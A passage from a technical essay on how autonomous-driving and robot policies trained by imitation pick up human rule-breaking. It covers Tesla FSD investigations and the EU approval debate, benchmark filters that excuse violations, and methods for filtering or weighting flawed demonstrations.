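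Copying human drivers is a less natural explanation for the incidents in a US investigation. In October 2025 NHTSA began examining about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD engaged, including cars entering junctions on red and moving into opposing lanes. Six reports described crashes after a car ran a red light. In its opening summary, the agency cites complaints that cars failed to detect or display the correct state of the signal. It also notes several incidents at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla had since taken action.

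A wrong signal on the display and a cluster of violations at one junction both suggest trouble with perception or with an unusual road layout. People rarely turn into oncoming traffic, so a car that copied them faithfully would rarely do so. The cause of red-light violations is less clear, because people do run red lights, mostly just after the change. Copying would be a plausible cause if the cars' violations were concentrated in the first second of red. A car that waits at a red light and then sets off while it is still red has more likely read the wrong signal.

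*Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA is evaluating a petition, supported by videos, which alleges that Cybercabs and automated Model Ys drive too fast in active school zones. The evaluation covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and as of mid-October the agency had not decided whether to open a full investigation. Passengers in a driverless taxi don't set a speed margin, so a driver's setting can't explain the alleged speeding. The car could have missed that the school zone was active, or learned from drivers who don't slow down there.

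Records of what the car detected would help in all these cases, but a stop sign shown on the screen may not reveal what determined the car's action, because Traficom describes the system as end-to-end, meaning that it operates as a single entity and not as separate functions. Patterns of behavior would be stronger evidence. Copied rolling stops should be more common at empty junctions, as they are among people, while perception faults should be more common in glare or rain, or when a branch hides the sign.

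The most direct test would be for Tesla to remove the rolled stops from the training data, keep everything else the same, and count how often the retrained car rolls through stop signs. Musk described a rough version of this test in 2023. Tesla had trained the car to stop, but it still rolled through at least one sign. One junction is too little evidence to judge how much the training helped. The evidence that the car copied human drivers is fairly good for that rolled stop, suggestive for speeding, and weak for red lights and wrong lanes.

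### Whether matching traffic is safer than obeying the limit

Tesla argues that matching traffic is sometimes the safer choice, even if the network did learn to speed from people. According to Traficom, the company says a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when others drive faster. In September 2023, carmakers made a related argument to a UN working party discussing the driver-assistance rule from which Tesla now seeks exemptions. The meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS* (2023) lists their reasons for leaving speed to the driver, including misread limits, ambiguous situations and traffic flow.

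The European Commission's research center gave this position some support. It presented research that found more crashes on roads where speeds varied more, and concluded that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing that of a few. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom backed leaving the choice to the driver, and the working party agreed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted cars to enforce the detected limit but let drivers override it with the accelerator pedal.

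A simple model shows why it matters how many cars obey. Suppose a share *p* of cars drives at the limit *L* and the rest drive at a higher speed *u*. The mean and variance of speed are then

$$\text{mean} = u - p(u-L), \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)(u-L)^2$$

If the speed limit is 50 km/h and other traffic drives at 60, having 10% of cars keep to the limit lowers the mean speed to 59 km/h but raises the standard deviation from 0 to 3 km/h. When half the cars keep to the limit, the mean is 55 km/h and the standard deviation peaks at 5 km/h. When all of them do, the mean is 50 km/h and the standard deviation returns to 0. A few law-abiding cars might therefore add risk from differences in speed, which would disappear if every car obeyed the limit. On a single-lane road, a car at the limit also slows everyone behind it, which lowers the mean further, but this model doesn't include that effect.

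The case for obeying the limit rests on average speed. Global Road Safety Facility (2023) cites an ETSC estimate that about 2,000 lives a year could be saved if average speed fell by 1 km/h on all EU roads. It also reports that between 35% and 75% of drivers, depending on the country, exceed the limit on urban roads. A car that matches these drivers fits in with the traffic but doesn't slow it down. As such cars become more common, they become part of the traffic that others match.

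The argument from traffic flow is strongest on a busy motorway, where a slow car forces others to brake or change lanes. It does not justify speeding on an empty road, where there is no traffic to match. It is also weak in a 30 km/h zone, where the people at risk are often walking or cycling. Braking distance, which excludes reaction time, grows with the square of speed, so it is more than twice as long at 44 km/h as at 30.

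Collision records do not settle the dispute. Tesla reports that its supervised system had 40 to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than hand-driven Teslas with active safety features on non-highway roads in North America. The company acknowledges that it did not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. The results also reflect the human supervisors, who can take over. Tesla also compared the North American system with European customers driving by hand, and the highway rates were almost identical, at 0.118 and 0.117 major collisions per million miles. Neither comparison isolates the effect of speed, because a system that never gets distracted could crash less often overall even if its speeding made some crashes more likely.

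### The European decision

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved the system on 10 April 2026. RDW says that it tested the system for more than a year and a half and that correct use contributes positively to road safety. It warns that the European and US versions are not comparable, which weakens the North American collision figures as evidence for Europe. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it did not rely solely on Tesla's information. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill.

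Speeding became the main objection elsewhere. The Swedish Transport Administration wrote on 30 April that EU states should reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to ignore speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). Estonia shared the concern but approved the system because the driver remains ultimately responsible. That reasoning works when the driver has chosen how far the car may exceed the limit, but it is less convincing when the car picks the higher speed itself and the driver has to notice and correct it.

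In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions. Germany's transport minister backed fast EU-wide approval in early October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). As conditions for its support, Germany wanted a new name for the system and a maximum speed margin of 10%, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese news report.

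On 3 November, RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, as Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The largest speed margin a driver can set fell from 50% to 10%. 凤凰网 adds that the margin now resets to zero whenever the car starts and that other speed-related functions are off by default. The system's European name became Tesla Assisted Driving.

These changes restrict what the network may do without changing what it has learned. In a correctly detected 30 km/h zone, the highest speed a driver can permit drops from 45 to 33 km/h. But the margin applies to the limit the car detects, so a car that misidentifies the zone as a 50 km/h street could still reach 55. The new cap's benefit in Brussels would therefore have depended on whether the car misread the signs or read them correctly and exceeded the limit anyway.

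Ten member states had approved the system by early November. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the population. A committee could vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Denmark's road authority says that if the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and the national approvals that depend on it will end too. If the committee approves it, Traficom expects the Commission to spend about two years adapting EU law to the new technology, after which any manufacturer could use it.

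## Adding rule scores to imitation, and excusing violations humans also commit

The new cap on Tesla's speed margin restricts a network that has already learned to drive. Researchers more often change the training itself. They train a planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path, both on human driving and on scores that a program computes from written rules. These scores can supply the outside standard that recordings lack. How well they counter copied violations depends on which rules the program checks and how it treats cases where the human driver broke one.

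### Scoring thousands of possible paths

Several later planners build on Hydra-MDP, which won a challenge on the NAVSIM driving benchmark. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra-MDP++*, describe an extended version that works as follows:

1. The researchers sample 700,000 four-second paths from a database of human driving and group similar ones together. The center of each group becomes a candidate, which gives a fixed set of several thousand paths.
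2. Before training, a program simulates every candidate in every training scene and scores it on each rule, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and not crossing on red.
3. The network learns to predict these scores from camera images. It has a separate output, called a head, for each rule, and another head that predicts which candidates resemble the human's path.
4. When driving, the network combines its predictions into one cost per candidate, and the car follows the cheapest.

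The imitation head's target for candidate T_i depends on its distance from the human's path T_H:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{-\|T_H - T_i\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|T_H - T_j\|^2}}$$

This is behavior cloning with some credit for near misses. The rule heads learn from pass-or-fail labels, which do not depend on what the human did. If S_i^im is the predicted imitation score and S_i^m the predicted score on rule *m*, the cost is

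$$\text{cost}_i = -\Big(k_{im}\log S_i^{im} + \sum_{m \in \text{penalties}} k_m \log S_i^m + k_w \log \sum_{m \in \text{weighted}} w_m S_i^m\Big)$$

Suppose the human ran a red light. The candidate that copies this has an imitation score of 0.10 and a traffic-light score of 0.01, while a candidate that stops has 0.02 and 0.99. Compared with stopping, running the light gains log 5, or 1.6, on imitation and loses log 99, or 4.6, on the rule, so with equal weights the car stops. If the rule's weight were a tenth as large, the loss would shrink to 0.46 and the car would run the light. Li and colleagues choose the weights by searching for the combination that performs best.

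Adding heads to score more rules helped modestly. With the smaller of two image networks, compliance with driving direction rose from 97.5 to 98.9% and lane keeping from 65.5 to 67.2%, while progress along the route fell from 80.4 to 79.2%. Traffic-light compliance was already 99.9% without its own head, so this benchmark is a weak test of whether rule scores prevent red-light running.

None of these rules covers stop signs or speed limits, so a planner could roll through a stop sign without losing points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that 65.1% of the scenes in NAVSIM's main test set contain traffic lights or signs, although the dataset does not label them for planners to learn from. Adding such labels improved the driving scores of several kinds of planner.

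### Adding reinforcement learning

Hydra-MDP learns from scores computed in advance. A planner can also learn by trial and error in simulation, through reinforcement learning, which favors actions that lead to higher rewards. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined this with imitation at Waymo, the self-driving company. Their policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

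The first term is the expected reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second is the behavior cloning objective on the human data D, weighted by λ. The reward is zero in normal driving and negative when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The policy learns everything else about driving by imitation.

The researchers used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A separate model picked out the segments most likely to lead to a collision or near miss, and the planners described below trained on the hardest 10%. They counted a ten-second segment as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

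| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method had 55% fewer failures than behavior cloning and 38% fewer than imitation in simulation, which lets the policy act during training. Across all segments, however, imitation in simulation failed slightly less often than the combined method. The combined method also covered less ground, though adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large loss of safety.

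This reward does not discourage copied violations. Lu and colleagues note that their planner gets no explicit reward for following traffic rules and learns to follow them through imitation. A car that rolls through an empty junction stays clear of other vehicles and the curb, so it gets the same reward as a car that stops, and the imitation term determines which behavior the planner learns.

Developers could add a penalty for rolling through, but the imitation term would still pull towards the drivers' habit. Treat the junction as one decision, and let *q* be the share of drivers who roll through, *p* the policy's probability of doing so and *c* the penalty divided by λ. The policy maximizes

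$$-c\,p + q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and the best *p* satisfies *q*/*p* − (1−*q*)/(1−*p*) = *c*. With the 44.5% of vehicles that failed to stop properly in Bicycle Colorado's recordings, a penalty of 1 lowers the policy's rate to 25.5%, a penalty of 10 to 4.2% and a penalty of 100 to 0.4%. The imitation term always keeps it above zero.

Some later planners use rule scores to improve the candidates themselves, without trial and error. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CLOVER*, point out that a path close to the human's can break a rule, while a distant one can be good. Their network generates 64 candidates per scene and learns to rank them. Its training examples include the human's path and paths that a program built from maps and checked against the rules. It scored 94.5 on NAVSIM's original measure, compared with 91.0 for the best version of Hydra-MDP++.

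### The human-reference filter

NAVSIM gives a planner camera images from a real drive, asks for a four-second path and simulates what would happen if the car followed it. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced version 2, which adds a second stage with synthetic images from positions near the human's path. The score for each path, called EPDMS, is

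$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,(\text{TTC}+\text{EP})+2\,(\text{LK}+\text{EC}+\text{HC})}{16}$$

The four multipliers check for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and running red lights. The weighted terms measure time to collision, progress, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. An otherwise perfect path loses all 100 points if it runs a red light, and 12.5 if it fails lane keeping.

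Version 2 also compares the planner with the human who drove the scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) writes out the rule for each measure *m*:

$$\text{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0 \\ m(\text{planner}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the human ran the red light, every planner passes the traffic-light check in that scene. According to *DriveWLA* (2026), the filter covers every measure except extended comfort, which compares successive plans. *WA-JEPA* (2026) adds that the filter applies only to the original scenes. The synthetic scenes have no human drive to compare with.

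Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the filter. The human's apparent violation may be an annotation error, or it may be a sensible maneuver, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. They also warn that the filter could hide important failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

The two reasons justify different amounts of leniency. If the map or the recorded signal is wrong, the check is unreliable for every path and should be dropped. If the human crossed the line to avoid an obstacle, only paths that do something similar should be excused. When the human simply broke the rule, neither reason applies, but the filter still removes the rule from the scene, so a score meant to correct copied violations has no effect where the demonstrator committed one.

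### When the filter writes training labels

A filter in a benchmark affects only how planners rank, unless developers also use the scoring program to create training labels, as the developers of GTRS did. GTRS is a planner whose scoring network builds on Hydra-MDP. In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) switched off the filter, reran the program that made GTRS's labels, and compared the results with the published labels for all 103,288 training scenes.

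In 12,576 scenes (12.2%), the human scored zero on at least one measure. The program then marked all 16,384 candidates as passing that measure, however they drove. The filter affected five of the measures used in training:

| Measure | Scenes where the human scored zero | Of these, scenes where every candidate failed | Median number of failing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 151 | 14,391 |
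| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 1,057 | 16,380 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 386 | 16,317 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 9 | 16,384 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 5 | 16,384 |

In about half of the traffic-light scenes, no candidate passed the check. This suggests that the label was wrong or the car was already in the junction, so dropping the check there loses little. In the other 1,099 scenes, at least one candidate obeyed the light, but the published labels no longer distinguish it from those that ran it. Overall, in 11,237 scenes (10.9%), the filter erased a distinction that GTRS would have learned from.

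Most of the affected scenes involve lane keeping, and a driver can fail that check without breaking the law. A path fails if it stays more than 0.5 m from the centerline of the route for two seconds straight, not counting junctions. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.9 m wide can drive 0.8 m off center without touching a line. A driver could also fail by changing lanes slowly or giving a cyclist a wide berth. In 32% of the lane-keeping scenes where the candidates differed, the human was never more than a metre from the centerline, and in 9% the human went more than 3.5 m away. Guo and colleagues counted how often the human failed the program's checks, so their count is a poor estimate of how often people broke the law.

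### One scene by hand

Consider an invented scene in which a van is parked partly in the lane. The human pulls out to 1.43 m from the centerline and stays more than 0.5 m away for 25 steps. This fails lane keeping, so the filter applies. Three candidates show what it does to the labels:

| Candidate | Greatest distance from centerline | Steps beyond 0.5 m | Original label | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
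| Follows the human | 1.43 m | 25 | fail | pass |
| Stays in the lane | 0.2 m | 0 | pass | pass |
| Swerves far out | 6.09 m | 33 | fail | pass |

The change is reasonable for the first candidate, makes no difference to the second, which may still hit the van and fail the collision check, and is a mistake for the third. Suppose the network gives the swerve a 10% chance of passing the lane-keeping check. Its training loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11, on the original "fail" label and −log 0.1, or 2.30, on the published "pass" label, so training pushes the network to rate the swerve's lane keeping higher.

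The 1.43 m, 6.09 m and 33 steps are medians that Guo and colleagues found for the humans and for the candidates whose labels changed. Only 9.1% of the changed lane-keeping labels belonged to candidates that stayed within half a metre either side of the human's path. If lane keeping were measured from the human's path instead of the centerline, 64% of the candidates with changed lane-keeping labels would still have failed. The idea that a planner should be free to do what the human did therefore justifies few of these changes. The other rules limit the harm, however, because 82% of the candidates with changed labels also failed another check.

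### What the labels did to the trained planner

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the released GTRS network could distinguish good lane keeping from bad. They used the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen passing candidate above a randomly chosen failing one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median AUC was 0.71 on test scenes where the human had failed lane keeping, and 0.98 on other test scenes with similar numbers of failing candidates. The Hydra-MDP network released alongside GTRS showed nearly the same gap, 0.66 against 0.98.

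The network had not trained on these scenes, so it had not simply memorized the altered labels. It may have learned to recognize situations in which drivers leave the centerline, and to predict a passing score for every path in them. But those scenes could also be harder to judge, so the researchers retrained the network.

They trained the released network for 300 more steps, three times with the published, altered labels and three times with the original ones. On the affected test scenes, the original labels raised the AUC from about 0.71 to between 0.82 and 0.84. The gap between affected and comparable scenes narrowed but did not close. The altered labels therefore caused a good part of the problem. The rest could be due to harder scenes or the network's earlier training with the filter.

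The planner's driving also changed. With the filter switched off for scoring, lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points on scenes where the human had failed one of the five measures, and by 0.3 to 0.7 points elsewhere. But successive plans became less consistent, which lowered extended comfort by 6 to 8 points on the affected scenes. Red-light and driving-direction scores did not clearly change, so the experiment does not show that the original labels made the planner follow traffic laws more closely.

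The overall score showed no clear change either. The three runs differed from their counterparts by −0.25, −0.21 and +0.10 points, roughly as the formula would predict. Lane keeping and extended comfort each make up an eighth of the weighted average. Across all test scenes, lane keeping rose by about 1 point and comfort fell by about 2, for an expected net loss of 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the total alone would not have revealed either change.

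Guo and colleagues also tried leaving the affected labels out of training. This treats the rule as unable to judge the scene, which suits annotation errors better than marking every path as a pass. It helped the planner less than restoring the correct distinction between paths. Lane keeping improved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points overall, with no clear gain on the affected scenes.

### When the human fails because of a software fault

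The filter can also hide failures unrelated to human driving. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, tested a planner that ignores all other traffic and drives straight ahead. In one documented NAVSIM software setup, it scored 79.6 on the main test set, higher than the 74.0 for a replay of the human drives.

A numerical fault in the simulator sent paths, including the human's, kilometers off the road. The human therefore failed the checks for drivable area, direction and lane keeping in almost every scene, so the filter passed every planner on those checks. When the researchers avoided the fault by calculating motion directly from the planned positions, the human scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3. With the fault present and the filter off, both scored zero, which would have alerted users to a problem.

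Wei and colleagues identify the numerical fault as the direct cause. Replacing the faulty calculation restored a sensible ranking even with the filter on. They could not tell how many published results the fault had affected. Guo and colleagues checked their own data and found no human path that had run away like this, so the fault does not explain their counts. Wei and colleagues recommend that benchmark users report how often the filter turns a failure into a pass. That figure would also help users see when ordinary human violations are weakening the score.

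### Planners that have to obey signs

A benchmark can avoid the filter's problem by checking each rule directly, regardless of what a human did. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) provides automatic checks for 34 traffic signs and 5,800 simulated test drives built around them. In some drives, the shortest route to the destination is illegal and a longer one is legal. The main score counts a drive as successful only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

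Eight standard planners succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0% of drives. The two trained by reinforcement learning did worst, at 2.9 and 3.2%, although one of them reached its destination more often than any other standard planner. It was rewarded for completing routes, so learning to do that well did not teach it to obey signs. These low scores are weak evidence of copied bad habits because the standard planners had no explicit access to the rules the signs impose.

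PlanT-2, a planner trained by imitation, initially had a success rate of 5.9%. The researchers gave it the identity of each sign and trained it further on about 29,000 drives by programs they had forced to obey the signs. Its success rate rose to 72.3%, and it obeyed the sign in 96.6% of drives. In most of its remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but never arrived. Imitation can therefore teach compliance when the demonstrators comply and the planner has the information it needs. In a smaller test on 580 drives, hiding the signs' identities cut the retrained planner's success rate from 72.8% to 15.4%, so lawful demonstrations would have achieved far less without that information.

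## Filtering, weighting and labelling uneven demonstrations

PlanT-2 learned to obey signs by copying programs that obey the law. Most developers have to use recordings of both careful and careless people instead. They can discard the poor recordings, give them less weight, or repair them. They can also label all the recordings by quality so that they can later prompt the policy for good behavior. Each method needs a measure of quality, and robotics researchers mostly use task success.

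### Better and worse robot operators

Robotics researchers often know who recorded each demonstration, so they can compare clones of skilled and unskilled people. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a benchmark for which six people steered simulated robot arms by remote control. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. The table gives the success rates of clones on two tasks, moving a can into a bin and fitting a square nut over a peg. The plain clone receives only the current observation, while the clone with memory is a recurrent network that also uses earlier ones.

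| Operators copied | Can, plain clone | Can, with memory | Nut, plain clone | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Adequate | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Inexperienced | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Experienced and adequate | 90.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

The inexperienced operators also completed the tasks, though more slowly, but clones trained on their recordings failed much more often. Adding these recordings to those of the experienced operators lowered the plain clone's success rate by 7 percentage points on the can task and 12 on the nut task. The clone with memory improved, and on the nut task it gained almost as much from the inexperienced operators' recordings as from the adequate operators'. Quality still mattered, because training on 200 demonstrations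 by a single experienced operator brought this clone to 84% on the nut task.

Researchers still use these recordings. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) tests a new kind of policy on three of the tasks. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses the recordings to test which demonstrations help diffusion policies, a type of policy that produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. The results depended on the task. For handing a hammer from one arm to another, some of the demonstrations did harm. For lifting a cube, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough. For the square nut, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate, so even the weaker operators' recordings were useful.

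Large pretrained models still have this problem. Agia and colleagues also fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose robot model, on demonstrations from a real robot arm. The model did better when they first removed the poor demonstrations, which suggests that its broad pretraining had not taught it to ignore them.

### Pauses that taught a robot to freeze

A recorded action can harm a policy even if the demonstrator never noticed it. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a robot model trained on 970,000 demonstrations. In one of its data sources, every demonstration began with a recorded action of zero, meaning no movement. A policy trained on this data often predicted zero and froze.

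The developers dropped the first step of every demonstration, which mostly stopped the freezing. They could not retrain RT-2-X, an older model with the same fault, so they always used its second most likely action instead of its first, and the robot performed much better. RT-2-X had evidently learned useful movements, but training on the recorded pauses had made it rank them second.

A program can find pauses by searching for runs of zeros, but a habit that looks like good work is harder to find.

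### A habit that is safe only for the demonstrator

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found such a habit in PDM-Lite, a program that drives in the CARLA simulator and provides demonstrations for policies that use cameras and laser sensors. PDM-Lite receives the exact position of every road user. By default it slows down for a pedestrian about to step into the road, even when a parked vehicle still hides that pedestrian from the camera.

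The researchers made PDM-Lite brake later and more sharply, stopping about four metres in front of a pedestrian who was by then in plain view. Policies trained on the adjusted driving hit pedestrians about a quarter as often. PDM-Lite's own pedestrian collision rate did not change.

Early braking is safe for a driver who knows about the hidden pedestrian, but the clone gets only a picture of a parked van. Suppose a pedestrian is about to emerge from behind 2% of parked vans. PDM-Lite brakes for those and drives past the others, but if the pictures look alike, the best-scoring clone gives braking a probability of 2% in all of them. If it takes the most likely action, it doesn't brake until the pedestrian appears. By then it is going faster than PDM-Lite ever was at that point, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do. Zimmerlin and colleagues think this mismatch explains a night-time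 collision they observed. They attribute the improvement to the clearer signal for braking, but the adjustment changed both when and how hard PDM-Lite braked, so their result can't show which mattered more.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) took the idea further. They made the demonstrator ignore pedestrians and traffic lights outside the camera's view, and slow down at night and in heavy rain. They also capped its speed at the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby cars, whichever was lower, because the policy gets no direct information about the limit. With the same amount of data, the trained policy's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on short routes, while the demonstrator's score stayed the same.

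Human drivers have private information too, such as what they saw down a side street before rolling through a stop sign. A developer who judged drivers by their own crashes would find nothing wrong with rolling through stop signs. Guo and colleagues see a parallel with the labels they studied, since in both cases a choice can affect what a policy learns without affecting the demonstrator's own score.

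### Filtering by what the clone does

If the demonstrator's results don't reveal a harmful habit, the clone's results might. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, use this idea in a method called Demo-SCORE. It needs a set of successful demonstrations and a way to tell whether the robot has succeeded:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at several points during training.
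2. Let each copy attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train small networks to predict from the robot's joint positions and similar readings whether an attempt will succeed. Choose the network that best predicts the outcomes for the last saved copy, which none of them trained on.
4. Apply this network to every moment of every demonstration. Discard the demonstrations whose average predicted chance of success is below the average for the attempts, and train a new policy on the rest.

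In a simulated version of the nut task that mixed one skilled person's demonstrations with those of two scripts, filtering the demonstrations raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. With only 10 attempts per saved copy of the policy, the rate still reached 92%. On four tasks with real robot arms, success rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. The method discarded demonstrations in which a person picked up a strawberry from above or a pen by the edge of its cap. Both grips had worked for the person but often failed when the robot copied them.

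Demo-SCORE needs both successes and failures to compare. It can also blame the wrong thing, since it looks for situations in which attempts tend to fail and not for the demonstrations that caused the failures. CUPID, the method that Agia and colleagues propose, estimates each demonstration's effect on success. For a demonstration ξ, it computes

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(o',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(o,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((o',a'),(o,a)\big)\Big]$$

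where τ is an attempt of T steps by the trained policy, and R(τ) is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The term ψ estimates how much the policy's log-probability of the action *a*′ would rise if training gave slightly more weight to the demonstrated pair (*o*, *a*):

$$\psi = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid o')^{\top}\, C^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(o,a)$$

Here ℓ is the training loss on that pair, and C is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, which affects how far the parameters shift when the training data changes. A demonstration scores high if training on it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and low if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely. Developers can then discard the lowest-scoring demonstrations without retraining the policy once per demonstration to find them.

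Agia and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and put it down. The researchers shifted the bin's weight so that sliding stopped working. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time, which left Demo-SCORE with no successes to learn from. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the data it selected succeeded 84 to 88% of the time. In another task, the arm pulled a book out sideways because of a white background, even when another book lay on top. Filtering raised success from 44% to 84%.

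CUPID's estimates are noisy when the robot makes few attempts, and computing them for every demonstration takes about as much computation as training the policy. Developers also have to choose how many demonstrations to discard. The method adds up the separate effects of each demonstration, so it misses cases where two demonstrations matter only in combination.

Neither method would penalize a rolled stop if success means arriving without a crash. Developers could instead count every rolled stop as a failure. But if the clone stops fully on 0.5% of approaches, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts contain no full stop, and Demo-SCORE would again have nothing to compare. CUPID might still work, as it did with the bin. A simpler solution is to filter the recordings directly, since a program that can recognize a rolled stop in the clone's driving can also recognize one in the recordings.

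### Weighting by estimated skill

Developers can also keep all the data and give more weight to skilled demonstrators, even without knowing in advance who they are. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, need only a record of who supplied each demonstration. They give demonstrator *i* a skill ρ_i(*o*) between 0 and 1, which can vary with the situation, so that one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. With |A| possible actions, their model assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy π_θ with probability ρ_i and otherwise picks at random. Training chooses the policy and the skills together to maximize

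$$\sum_i \sum_{(o,a)\in D_i} \log\Big[\rho_i(o)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid o) + \frac{1-\rho_i(o)}{|A|}\Big]$$

where D_i is the data from demonstrator *i*. If every skill equals 1, this is ordinary behavior cloning. Otherwise, differentiating it with respect to the policy's parameters shows that each example counts with the weight

$$w = \frac{\rho_i(o)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}{\rho_i(o)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid o) + (1-\rho_i(o))/|A|}$$

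which is the estimated probability that the person chose the action through skill and not at random. Take a chess position with 30 legal moves and a move to which the current policy gives a probability of 1%. If a player with a skill of 0.9 makes it, the example gets a weight of 0.73. If a player with a skill of 0.1 makes it, the weight is 0.03.

Beliaev and colleagues tested the method on grid puzzles, chess endgames and the robomimic recordings. It beat the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, and matched policies trained only on high-quality demonstrations.

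The method assumes that mistakes are random, so it fails when demonstrators share a bad habit. Suppose every driver rolls through a stop sign 99.5% of the time and the only choices are to roll or stop. The model fits this perfectly if the best policy is always to roll through and every driver has a skill of 0.99, because 0.99 + 0.01/2 = 0.995. If one driver in this group always stopped, the model would give that driver a skill of zero. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy can look like a less skilled version of a different one, and they prove that under certain conditions the data still identify the right policy. The proof doesn't apply here, because it also assumes that people err in the way the model describes.

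### What a weight of 199 costs

Developers who can recognize full stops could set the weights themselves, for instance to the 199 that makes full stops half of what the network learns from. The cost is that a few recordings then dominate. A standard measure of this is the effective number of examples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 recorded approaches, 5 of which end in a full stop, it gives:

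| Treatment of full stops | Share of the training signal | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| Weight of 199 | 50% | 20 |
| Weight of 1,791 | 90% | 6 |
| Rolled stops discarded | 100% | 5 |

With a weight of 199, each full stop supplies 10% of the training signal. If one of those drivers stopped only to answer the phone, that stop would still strongly affect what the clone learns. A company with a million recorded approaches would have 5,000 full stops, so it could use the same weight without giving any single stop much influence. It could also record more full stops by hiring careful drivers, as Tesla did with its trained operators.

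Size does not solve another problem, which is that people stop for reasons. If a share *q* of drivers stop in some situation and each stop gets a weight of *w*, the clone's best-scoring probability of stopping there is

$$\frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

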